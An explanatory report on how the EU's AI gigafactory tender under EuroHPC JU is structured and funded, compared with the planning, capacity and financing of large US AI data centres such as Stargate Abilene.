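# EU AI Gigafactories and Large US AI Data Centres: Funding, Capacity, Safety and Accountability

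## What are AI gigafactories and large AI data centres?

An AI data centre is a building or, more often, a group of buildings full of computers for training and running artificial intelligence models. An AI gigafactory is a very large AI data centre in the European Union that wins support under a particular public programme. Similar American sites are mostly private, often much larger, and have no official definition. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of the largest sites, counts neighbouring buildings as one data centre if they have the same operator or hardware owner and are within roughly ten kilometres of each other.

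The EU is developing gigafactories through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), in which the EU and participating states pool money for supercomputers. EuroHPC JU already oversees 19 smaller sites, called AI factories, and in July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven gigafactories, according to its *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). A finished gigafactory must have at least the computing power of 75,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip used as an industry yardstick. This minimum follows from a rule in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) that a gigafactory must have three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factory. That factory is JUPITER in Germany, which has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s. Bidding for the larger class of gigafactory closed on 3 December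 2026, and EuroHPC JU has extended bidding for the smaller class until 4 February 2027, so no gigafactory exists yet. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that one American campus, at Abilene in Texas, had the equivalent of about 1,019,000 H100s on 1 November 2026.

The two efforts became public within a month of each other. On 21 January 2025, President Donald Trump announced Stargate, a venture to build data centres for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle stood with him at the White House (Nolan, 2025, *What is the 'Stargate' AI project?*). In February 2025, the European Commission launched InvestAI, an initiative that included money for AI gigafactories, at the AI summit in Paris.

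### What the buildings contain

Most of the money and electricity go to the computing equipment. The main chips are AI accelerators, which are built for the arithmetic of AI models, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU, and Amazon has one called Trainium.

Accelerators must constantly exchange intermediate results, so engineers pack them close together. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia rack, the GB200 NVL72, which holds 72 accelerators in a cabinet a little over two metres tall with a footprint of about half a square metre. The rack draws more than 100 kilowatts, as much as 100 American homes, while a rack in an ordinary data centre draws about 10 kilowatts. Fast links connect the chips inside a rack, and a network of switches and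 fibre connects the racks. Ordinary processors feed data to the accelerators, and storage systems hold the training data and saved copies of the model.

Air cannot carry that much heat away from such a small space, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on top of the chips and passes its heat to water, which carries it outdoors. The operator can release the heat there through evaporative cooling towers, which consume a lot of water, or air-cooled chillers, which consume far less but tend to need more electricity. Both are large and stand in the open, so Epoch AI counts their fans in satellite images to estimate how much power a building can use.

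The electricity comes from the grid through a substation, from a power plant on the site, or from both. The Stargate campus at Abilene has a 350-megawatt gas plant, which Oracle has described as a backup to the grid (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want*). Many sites also keep diesel generators for emergencies.

All this is capital expenditure, meaning money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the typical cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing hardware, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. EuroHPC uses a narrower figure, "IT CAPEX", to calculate how much public money a gigafactory may receive. This figure includes accelerators, storage, networking, racks, their dedicated cooling and the system software, but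 not the building.

### Training and inference

A model is in practice a very long list of numbers called weights. Training produces these weights. The computers run data through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, adjust all the weights slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Thousands of accelerator chips share the work and must combine their results at every step, so a slow network leaves these expensive chips idle.

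The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it uses, or FLOP. For Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, Epoch AI uses a figure of about 500 trillion trillion (5 × 10²⁶). That many operations would take a 2024 iPad Pro about 400,000 years. Grok 4 was a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The computation used to train frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year.

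Inference means running a trained model to answer users or do work. The weights stay fixed and each request needs only a small group of chips, so a company can spread inference over many sites. Distance from users hardly matters. Epoch AI estimates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes roughly ten seconds to write a thousand words. Developers can therefore build data centres wherever they can get power.

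The same hardware can train AI models and run them, and a large site usually has several jobs going at once. Its total capacity therefore limits the size of any training run there, but is a poor guide to how large the current run is.

### Why chip counts mislead

Nvidia began selling the H100 in 2022, and its later accelerators are several times as fast. A bare count of chips says little unless the generation is known, and analysts convert the count into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI does it this way:

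H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is the peak rate of one H100 in eight-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use. Nvidia's data sheet gives double that rate, but only for calculations in which the chip can skip half the numbers. One Abilene building holds around 50,000 GB200 accelerators, or about 127,000 H100-equivalents.

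Product names can make chip counts ambiguous. TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* reports "up to 50,000 Nvidia GB200 NVL72s" in the first buildings. An NVL72 is a rack of 72 accelerators, so this literally means up to 3.6 million accelerators. In Epoch AI's experience, people who write this usually mean 50,000 single chips.

EuroHPC has published its own conversion scores for the tender. They show how few new chips a bidder needs to reach the 75,000 minimum:

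| Accelerator | EuroHPC score per chip | Chips needed for 75,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 75,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 3.44 | about 21,800 |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 4.55 | about 16,500 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 7.26 | about 10,300 |

EuroHPC and Epoch AI both use a unit called the H100-equivalent, but they define it differently. For each number format, EuroHPC combines two rates, the speed of the chip's arithmetic (C) and the speed at which its memory can supply numbers (M), as 1 ÷ (1/M + 1/C), so slow memory lowers a fast chip's score. For eight-bit work on a GB200, Nvidia's published specifications give a C of 5,000 trillion operations a second and, under EuroHPC's formula, an M of 4,000 trillion, which combine to about 2,222 trillion. EuroHPC then takes a weighted sum over seven formats and divides it by the H100's total.

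Two of the seven formats are four-bit, and together they carry 22.5% of the weight. The H100 scores zero on both, whereas newer Nvidia chips are very fast at one of them. Applying the formula to Nvidia's specifications reproduces the GB200's score of 3.44. Without the four-bit formats, the score drops to about 2.4, close to the 2.5 that Epoch AI's method implies. The 50,000 chips in that Abilene building would count as 172,000 H100-equivalents in the tender, while a gigafactory that just reached 75,000 with GB200s would appear in Epoch AI's database at about 55,000. Neither unit is wrong, because four-bit arithmetic is useful for inference and less so for training, but comparing the EU's figures with Epoch AI's without correcting for the difference overstates the EU's relative capacity.

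Newer chips also provide more computing power per watt. Microsoft is taking over an expansion next to the Stargate buildings. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects that the expansion will provide 1,481,000 H100-equivalents from 672 megawatts of computing hardware, assuming Microsoft installs Nvidia's Rubin chips. The Stargate campus has 824 megawatts but about a third less computing power.

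### IT power and total power

Those megawatts are IT power, the electrical capacity that serves the computing hardware. Total facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. According to Epoch AI, for every 100 watts that reach the accelerators at a site full of GB200s, the servers use 153 watts in total, all the IT equipment uses 174, and the whole facility uses 244.

To get from IT power to total power, Epoch AI multiplies by about 1.2 for hyperscalers, the few companies that run cloud computing at global scale (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google), and by 1.4 for everybody else. For Stargate Abilene:

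824 MW of IT power × 1.4 ≈ 1,150 MW of total facility power

Epoch AI's own estimate for the site, based on six separate pieces of evidence, is 147 megawatts per building, or 1,176 megawatts for all eight. Articles that put Abilene at 0.8 gigawatts and at 1.2 gigawatts may therefore both be right. O'Brien reports 2.1 gigawatts of "computing capacity" for Stargate and Microsoft's expansion together, but the figures add up to that only if they measure total facility power.

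EuroHPC requires a completed gigafactory to support an "IT load" of at least 120 megawatts, or 150 for the larger class, unless the bidder can justify less. It defines IT load as the power for computing equipment "inclusive of" the infrastructure that sustains it, such as mechanical systems, but it is unclear whether this covers the power for cooling. If it does, the 120-megawatt minimum could mean as little as 86 megawatts for computing equipment, assuming total power is 1.4 times that amount.

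All the power figures are capacities, and average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity. Most figures for American sites are outside estimates. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* states that they fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The figure for Abilene is more reliable because Oracle told investors in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts.

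### Who does what at one site

Several companies often share responsibility for a large data centre. A developer finds land, secures power and puts up the buildings. Another firm may buy the chips and servers, which are the most expensive part of the site. A cloud operator runs the machines and rents out time on them, and a model developer uses that time to train models and serve customers. At Abilene, Crusoe is building the data centre, Oracle owns the chips and runs the cloud service, and OpenAI uses them. Crusoe shares the developer's role with Lancium, which provided the land and power supply, according to TechRepublic.

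Other companies handle more of these roles themselves. Google designs accelerators, owns data centres and trains its own models in them. Microsoft will own and use the site that Crusoe is building next to Stargate. This expansion was originally for OpenAI and Oracle, but OpenAI decided to put the capacity elsewhere. A gigafactory's roles will also be divided, between a consortium that builds and runs the site, public authorities that buy part of the computing time, and commercial customers that buy the rest.

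The division makes responsibility hard to trace. An air-pollution permit may be issued to the company that runs the generators, while the duties in an AI law fall on whoever trains the model, who may be a tenant. Epoch AI says it sometimes cannot tell who uses a site, or how much of it they use, even after a thorough analysis, because rental agreements are often secret.

### Why governments care

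Computing capacity limits who can build frontier models. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, November 2025) projected that, if trends held, the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Few companies can pay for that, and not many countries can easily power it. Epoch AI expected American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average US electricity generation, but about half of France's and 90% of Britain's.

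It also affects how fast construction goes. Crusoe began clearing land at Abilene in May 2024. The first building was running 16 months later, and Epoch AI estimates that all eight were running after 29 months. EuroHPC expects to choose its gigafactories in early 2027 and expects the first stage of each to be operating within 18 months. People who worry about the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether building faster is good.

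A gigawatt site is almost impossible to hide, which gives governments something physical to inspect. But satellite images of its cooling fans do not show which model is being trained inside or what tests the developer has run on it.

Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Stargate Abilene at $31.2 billion, and EuroHPC expects a gigafactory to need at least €4–5 billion. In Europe, public money will buy computing time years in advance to make the gigafactories easier to finance, so taxpayers carry part of the risk that other customers never come. In the United States, private investors put up most of the capital, but the sites draw on shared grids and can receive tax relief, so some of the cost can fall on other electricity customers and taxpayers.

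## How does the EU plan to select and pay for its gigafactories?

Consortia of companies, investors and public bodies will raise the money for the EU's gigafactories, build them and run them. The EU does not intend to own the sites, but it and its member states will buy computing time from the winning consortia for five years. The EU has firmly committed only €1 billion to the programme, although politicians and journalists usually describe it as a €30 billion programme.

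### From five sites to seven

The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for gigafactories when it launched InvestAI in February 2025, and it later set the number of sites at up to five. It then asked for expressions of interest, non-binding statements from groups that would like to build a gigafactory, and received 76, for 60 possible sites in 16 member states. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), a critique of the programme, quotes a September 2025 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said the private sector's response "was overwhelming". Because the statements were non-binding and took little effort to write, their number was a poor guide to how many groups would invest billions of euros.

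EuroHPC JU existed to buy supercomputers until Council Regulation 2026/150, in force since 20 January 2026, also gave it a mandate for gigafactories. Under the regulation's main financial terms, the EU may buy computing time worth up to 17% of what a consortium spends on computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match the EU's contribution.

A member state that wanted a gigafactory on its territory had to promise its share of the funding before the call for bids opened. In a note written before the call, EuroHPC JU allowed states that had not finished their 2026 budgets to make a provisional promise and confirm it six weeks before bidding closed. EuroHPC JU also explained how states might use money from the EU's post-pandemic recovery fund, so some of the "national" share could come from the EU.

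At that point each consortium could choose either an upfront grant towards the computing equipment or an off-take contract, which is a promise to buy some of the site's output over about five years. EuroHPC JU intended the two to be worth the same, so it planned to increase the off-take payments because money that arrives later is worth less.

The note gave February 2026 as the earliest date for the call, and EuroHPC JU published the call on 30 July. By then, the plan no longer included an up-front grant, only the off-take contract, and the maximum number of sites had risen to seven. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* attributes the increase to strong interest in 2025. EuroHPC JU expects the seven sites to be in at least seven member states, so the increase also lets more governments host one.

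In 2025, the €20 billion figure was the size of a fund. In November 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reported that one group of bidders now described InvestAI as €30 billion, of which €20 billion would come from private companies and €10 billion from EU and national budgets.

### What the tender offers

EuroHPC JU has divided the tender into two lots by size, and each site's construction into two phases. Phase 1 is a first installation, which the current EU budget can support. Phase 2 expands it to full size.

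| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, Phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, Phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site, Phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, Phase 2 (not yet firm) | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| National money per site | at least as much as the EU's | at least as much as the EU's |
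| Power, Phase 1 (indicative) | 15–30 MW | 20–50 MW |
| Minimum IT load, Phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

The H100-equivalents here follow EuroHPC's own definition, which rates new chips higher than Epoch AI's does. Even by this measure, Phase 1 is modest, since a Lot 1 site could open with barely more computing power than JUPITER has now.

The sizes are minimums. A consortium may build as much as it likes, but EuroHPC JU will not pay more than the amounts in the table. It may also pay less, because the 17% limit applies in each phase. To draw the full €1 billion for a Lot 2 site, a consortium has to spend this much on computing equipment over both phases:

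€1 billion ÷ 0.17 ≈ €5.9 billion

To receive the full €500 million in Lot 1, a project would have to spend about €2.9 billion on computing equipment. Even if all of the €4–5 billion minimum for a whole gigafactory went on computing equipment, the EU would contribute only €680–850 million, so only a considerably more expensive site can receive the full €1 billion.

A site that just meets the minimum would probably collect far less than the maximum in the table. Epoch AI's figures for Stargate Abilene imply about $21 billion of servers and networks for some 1.4 million H100-equivalents in EuroHPC's unit, or roughly $15,500 each. At that price, 100,000 of them would cost about $1.6 billion, and 17% of that is about $260 million. A European consortium would no doubt pay more per chip than Oracle does, and EuroHPC's definition of computing equipment is a little wider than Epoch AI's, but these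 differences are unlikely to quadruple the cost. Headline totals that add up the maximums are therefore right only if every winner builds well beyond what the tender requires.

A consortium may also spread a gigafactory over several sites. At least one must reach 75,000 H100-equivalents by Phase 2, and a project that crosses borders may have only one site per country. If only one site is full-sized, EuroHPC JU divides the EU money in proportion to the number of chips at each site. In its example, a Lot 2 project opens with 40,000 chips in one country and 10,000 in another, and the first site gets four fifths of the €200 million. Several states can also jointly match the EU's money.

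### How the off-take model works

The public sector acts as an anchor customer, meaning a large, long-term buyer whose contract makes the rest of the business easier to finance.

1. EuroHPC JU signs a framework contract with the winning consortium, expected to last six and a half years, and a first specific contract that sets the amount for Phase 1.
2. The consortium has up to 18 months to install the first machines. It pays for the site, the building, the chips and the staff, and receives nothing under the contract during this time.
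3. EuroHPC JU has the installation audited. Once it accepts the result, the site opens.
4. For the next five years the EU and the participating states pay for computing time at the prices in the consortium's bid.
5. If money for Phase 2 becomes available, EuroHPC JU signs further contracts. The consortium then has up to 12 months to install the rest.

EuroHPC JU's preliminary slides for prospective bidders, *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), described payments at the end of each quarter for services already delivered. If a Lot 2 consortium spent €1.2 billion on computing equipment in Phase 1, 17% of that would be €204 million, so the EU would pay the fixed limit of €200 million. The host state would add another €200 million. Spread evenly over five years, the €400 million would come to €20 million a quarter. The first payment would arrive perhaps 21 months after signature, when the consortium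 would already have spent the full €1.2 billion on equipment and a good deal more on the building.

The delay reduces the value of the EU's €200 million. If, for illustration, the consortium's investors want a return of 8% a year, the money is worth only about €146 million when the contract is signed. The earlier design would have made up the difference, but the July tender sets the EU's payments as fixed sums in euros, which makes it less generous than the grant it replaced. In return, taxpayers are better protected, because the EU will not have paid anything under the contract to a consortium that runs out of money halfway through construction.

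In return for the payments, the consortium has to deliver computing time, and EuroHPC JU expects prices to reflect the "exceptional volume discounts" that large long-term customers get. It is buying a managed service rather than bare machines. Part of the time comes with software for developing models, and part comes as ready-made AI services for public administrations and small companies. A bidder must quote an hourly price for each type of chip, for the whole length of the contract. The public side will therefore pay more than the market price if computing gets cheaper, as it has tended to when new chips arrive, and less if computing becomes scarce. If market prices do fall, the site will have a steadier income than its competitors. For Phase 2, the price per unit of performance may not rise above the level in the original bid.

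The main dispute about the tender is whether the guarantee is large enough. *Ausverkauft* (Bernhard, 2026) reported that Tim Höttges, the chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, told a press conference in November 2026 that he was "somewhat disappointed". Höttges said the original idea had been to guarantee use of 30–35% of a site. In his reading, this share now applies only to the computing part, which leaves 10–15% at most. He said his investors could not finance that for now, and that land and electricity were not the limiting factors.

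The EU's 17% and an equal national share would cover 34% of the spending on computing equipment. That is about 23% of the total construction cost, using Epoch AI's typical split between equipment and buildings. Adding five years of electricity, staff and interest to the total lowers the public share further, so his figure of 10–15% is plausible. However, it depends on running costs that a consortium would know but outsiders can only guess.

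Höttges also complained that operators must keep 60% of their capacity free for the public sector and bear high costs for idle machines. This is harder to reconcile with the tender's budget rules, in which 60% is the share of *publicly bought* computing time in Lot 2 that goes to development platforms and the machines they run on. The other 40% is for ready-made services. It is unclear which obligation he meant.

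Deutsche Telekom is a likely bidder, so it has an interest in better terms, but it already sells this kind of computing. Its AI data centre in Munich opened in February 2026 at a cost of about €1 billion. The centre is sold out, and the company is expanding it to 20 megawatts for almost another €250 million. Ferri Abolhassan, who runs the company's IT services arm, said at the same event that money, sites and even power were available, but that everyone offering them asked whether he could find enough customers. The Munich site suggests that the company can find customers for 20 megawatts, but a Lot 1 gigafactory needs six times that capacity.

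### Which money is firm

The EU's €1 billion for Phase 1 comes from its current long-term budget, which ends in 2027. Of this, €400 million is for the four Lot 1 sites and €600 million is for the three Lot 2 sites. The states must add at least another €1 billion. EuroHPC JU treats these national contributions as firm too, although some governments have yet to confirm theirs for Lot 1.

The next €4 billion from the EU is an estimate, and EuroHPC JU can award it only after 31 December 2027. First, the EU must adopt its 2028–2034 budget, set up a successor to EuroHPC JU, and approve the spending year by year. The consortium must also have met its Phase 1 obligations. States would match this money too, bringing the public total to €10 billion.

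The remaining €20 billion is private investment, which EuroHPC JU's launch announcement describes as "expected". Nobody has committed to providing it at programme level. It would have to come from the consortia's own shareholders and lenders, who will look at the guarantee that Höttges described. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reported on the day the call opened that only about €1 billion of the €30 billion was committed. Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026) reported that almost €10 billion in public support was available, but that is the maximum if Phase 2 goes ahead in full.

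The firm public funding for a single site is small. A Lot 1 winner can count on €200 million from the EU and its host state together, which is 4–5% of the minimum investment in a gigafactory, and a Lot 2 winner can count on €400 million, or 8–10%. A bank that lends against guaranteed income will count those sums in full but give less weight to Phase 2 funding.

Bidders must also make firmer commitments than the EU does. Each bid must contain a binding roadmap to full size, while the EU's money for that expansion depends on negotiations among 27 governments and the European Parliament. A consortium can wait for the funds before starting the publicly backed expansion, but it has to choose a site, secure the power and persuade investors on the assumption that the funds will arrive.

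### How EuroHPC JU will choose

To qualify, a consortium needs an average turnover of more than €200 million a year, according to the June slides. Within the last three years, it must also have built and operated an AI facility of at least 5 megawatts and earned at least €5 million from a range of customers. These requirements are low for a project that must eventually support 120 or 150 megawatts. The lead member must be under European control, but companies from many other countries, including the United States, may take part.

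Independent experts score the bids that pass on technical quality, the likely effect on Europe's AI industry, and whether the finances are sound. An accredited financial institution also examines the business plan. EuroHPC JU then combines the experts' score with one for the site's planned number of chips and services, and another for price, with the cheapest bid getting the most points. It offers contracts in order of ranking until the EU money runs out. The slides mention a reserve list for good bids that don't win a contract.

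The scoring gives bidders conflicting incentives. They earn points for charging public customers a low price, but this reduces income per hour and makes the business plan look weaker. They also earn points for a larger site, but beyond a certain size public funding stops increasing and the operator has to find even more private customers.

National governments pay half of the public money but are not supposed to pick the winner, because EU state-aid law restricts subsidies that a government gives to companies of its choosing. If EuroHPC JU makes the choice, the subsidy is harder to attribute to the state. In an earlier note, EuroHPC JU therefore warned governments against discussing the content of future bids with particular consortia, and even against limiting their funding promise to one type of project. The separation is incomplete, because participating states sit on the Governing Board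 that takes the final decision, and public bodies in some countries belong to the consortia.

A state's promise covers whichever winner builds on its territory. If none does, the state owes nothing, though it may still buy computing time from a gigafactory elsewhere.

### The deadline has moved twice

Bidding for both lots was due to close on 12 November 2026. In October the deadline was extended to 3 December. On 5 November EuroHPC JU extended it again, to 4 February 2027, but only for Lot 1. It said this would give all member states time to complete their "national budgetary procedures" and submit their financial commitments.

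According to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026), the Commission extended the deadline in October after receiving no bids. That may be true, but it is very weak evidence of a lack of interest, because the report appeared on 22 October, three weeks before the original deadline. Bidders for large public contracts usually file in the last days, since an early bid has no advantage and gives up the chance to improve the price or add a partner.

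National budgets are a simpler explanation for both delays. States had to confirm their funding six weeks before bidding closed, and until they did, a consortium could not be sure how much its host would pay. The cut-off was originally 1 October. When the bidding deadline moved to 3 December, the cut-off moved to 22 October, the day of the press report. If the same rule still holds, governments backing a Lot 1 site have until 24 December. In the tender text of late July, the annex for national commitments is empty, with a note that they would follow when the call opened. This also suggests that governments were running late from the start.

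In November, for technical reasons, EuroHPC JU discarded all draft and finished bids in its submission system and asked bidders in both lots to file again through new links.

The delays are short compared with the steps that remain. The June slides allowed about seven weeks for checking, scoring and ranking the bids, so results would come in late January 2027 for Lot 2 and late March for Lot 1. EuroHPC JU signs contracts after that, and if it signs the first in March 2027, those sites must open by September 2028. The publicly supported expansion to full size cannot begin before 2028, and installation can take up to 12 months, so the expansion could easily run into 2029. A consortium with enough private money could move faster.

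### Who is bidding

EuroHPC JU's tender page does not list bidders, and as of 5 December 2026, two days after the Lot 2 deadline, it was not publicly clear who had bid. Several groups had announced plans or appeared in press reports, but that does not confirm that they bid.

The most detailed public plan is AI Gigafactory Northern, which five companies presented on 16 November. Nokia would supply the network. Two AI cloud companies, Nscale from Britain and Verda from Finland, would provide the platforms for training and running models. The other members are the telecoms operator Telia and Skeleton, an Estonian maker of energy storage. The companies have named sites at Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia and Valmiera in Latvia, according to Stan, and are still looking for one in Sweden. The four sites would operate as a single gigafactory.

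Under the tender's rules, experts can award points to a project spread across several countries for helping their AI industries at once. But when EuroHPC JU scores a project's size, it counts only sites that are full-sized gigafactories on their own. If Northern has one large site and three small ones, the small ones add nothing to that score. Each host government must also make its own financial commitment, so the project depends on four national budgets, while most rivals depend on one.

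Spain's candidate has a strong public element, with members including SETT, the state's technology investment company, and the Catalan government. Other members include Telefónica, the construction group ACS, the bank Santander and the AI company Multiverse Computing. In late September, Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) reported that the bid was far from meeting the EU's deadline, then 12 November.

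The state development bank, Banco Português de Fomento, is steering Portugal's bid, which centres on the port of Sines. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports that up to €200 million of public money would go to computing time, and that EuroHPC JU would match it. The €200 million equals what a host state must contribute to a Lot 2 site in Phase 1, so Portugal may be aiming for Lot 2, the larger class. The article also reports that German investors are interested but worry about bureaucracy.

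Germany has several possible bidders, one of which has lost partners. Deutsche Telekom had not decided to invest when Höttges spoke in November, but said that it would build in Bavaria if it went ahead. Rhein-Zeitung also named Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl. In October the construction company Hochtief was preparing its own bid, according to FinanzNachrichten.de's *Bericht: Hochtief plant Bewerbung für KI-Gigafactory-Förderung* (2026), which relied on the business daily Handelsblatt. By early December it had lost two partners, the telecoms group Vodafone and the hosting company Ionos, according to Seyfferth's *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* (2026), which also relied on Handelsblatt. The news broke on 3 December, the day Lot 2 closed. Hochtief was still planning to bid, and if it is aiming for Lot 1, it has two months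 to replace them.

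## How are the large US projects planned and financed?

Companies choose the sites for large US AI data centres, largely according to where they can get electricity soonest, and fund them from profits, shareholders and lenders. The United States has no equivalent of the EuroHPC tender, and no public body decides how many of these centres the country should have, how big they should be or where they should go. Companies can also drop a plan without asking a government, as OpenAI did at Abilene in March 2026.

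Stargate looks like an exception because Trump announced it at the White House, but it is a private venture and its "$500 billion" is the partners' own target. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven US sites in April 2026, with about 9.6 gigawatts of planned total power between them. At Epoch AI's typical construction cost, those sites come to only about half the target:

9.6 GW of total power ÷ 1.4 ≈ 6.9 GW of IT power

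6.9 GW × $38 billion ≈ $260 billion

To reach $500 billion, the partners would need to add sites, pay much more per gigawatt, or count later spending, such as replacing the chips.

### Spending plans for 2026 and 2027

Stargate is only part of the building boom. The biggest spenders are Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent company Alphabet, and Meta, which owns Facebook. All four updated their forecasts for 2026 when they published third-quarter results in October. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, set the new forecasts beside the earlier ones:

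| Capital expenditure for 2026 | January forecast | July forecast | October forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion |

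The total of about $700 billion that circulated earlier in the year is therefore slightly too low. Only Microsoft has lowered its forecast since July, and the cut is a sign of slow construction more than of weak demand. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that other companies had been late in delivering capacity to Microsoft (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*).

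These are worldwide totals, and they cover more than AI. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) notes that Amazon's figure includes robots and satellites. In the third quarter, about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. The other 35% went on data centres, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. Most of the money therefore buys equipment whose cost has to be recovered quickly.

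In the third quarter, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. At that rate, they spend the equivalent of the EU programme's full €30 billion in about two weeks.

The companies have not yet given spending figures for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) gives a 2027 figure of $300 billion for Alphabet, but this looks like an analysts' estimate. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' combined spending will probably reach $1 trillion. According to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026), Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global, expected $1.2 trillion across the technology sector, up from $790 billion in 2026 and $404 billion in 2025.

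### Where the money comes from

The simplest way for a company to pay for a data centre is with cash from its other business. Free cash flow is what remains of that cash after capital expenditure. The four companies' combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, and in the latest quarter Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more than they took in. Amazon (2026) reported that its operating cash flow rose 29% to $168.3 billion over twelve months, but that its free cash flow was negative $42.4 billion. Microsoft can still cover its spending with its own cash, and Hood expects that to last through its financial year to June 2027.

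A company that runs short of cash can sell new shares. Alphabet raised $84.8 billion this way in June 2026, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway. Existing shareholders then own a smaller part of the business, but Alphabet does not have to repay the money.

A company that sells bonds gives up no ownership, but it owes interest and repayment however its AI investments turn out. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in a single offering in October 2025. Its bondholders have a claim on the whole company, including its advertising income, so their repayment doesn't depend on any particular data centre making money.

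Meta has also used a more complicated structure, in which a special-purpose company exists only to own one project and Meta rents the finished site on a long lease. Outside investors supply most of the company's money, often through private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks, and the rent repays them. Meta owns 20% of two such projects, in Louisiana and Texas, which are together expected to cost $41 billion, according to Fitzgerald. Meta's share is about $8 billion, and other investors must provide the remaining $33 billion. Meta will start paying rent in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029.

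The Louisiana deal lets Meta report less debt and leave the site if demand disappoints, but Meta has kept some of the risk. When Meta announced the venture in October 2025, it said that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital would own 80% of the venture and Meta the rest. The first lease term is only four years, with options to extend. To reassure the investors, Meta also guaranteed part of the site's value for the first 16 years, so it may have to make a capped payment if it leaves.

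Structures like this make capital expenditure an incomplete measure of what is being built, because Meta's figure will never include most of the $33 billion. Future commitments can be larger still. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion in future purchases and another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that these commitments run past 2031. They cover energy and inventory as well as computing capacity. Alphabet's capital expenditure will include some of them when the equipment arrives, so adding the commitments to capital expenditure would count some money twice.

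Developers without a large business of their own usually can't borrow until a customer has promised to pay for capacity. Big cloud companies also get such commitments. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing services between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses them. EuroHPC's off-take contracts work the same way, but Anthropic's commitment to Microsoft alone is more than four times the maximum public funding for all seven gigafactories.

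Chip makers also invest in the companies that use their chips. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The letter did not bind either company to the full amount. Similarly, Amazon, which designs the Trainium chip, owns part of Anthropic and has built a huge campus for it in Indiana. These deals give a young company computing power that it could not otherwise afford. They also make demand look stronger than it is, because the customer buys from the supplier partly with the supplier's own money. If the customer fails, the supplier loses both the sales and its investment.

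### Building Abilene

The Abilene site combines most of these arrangements. Oracle rents the buildings and runs its chips there for OpenAI. Crusoe announced in May 2025 that it and two investment firms, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, had increased the total debt and equity for the eight buildings to $15 billion.

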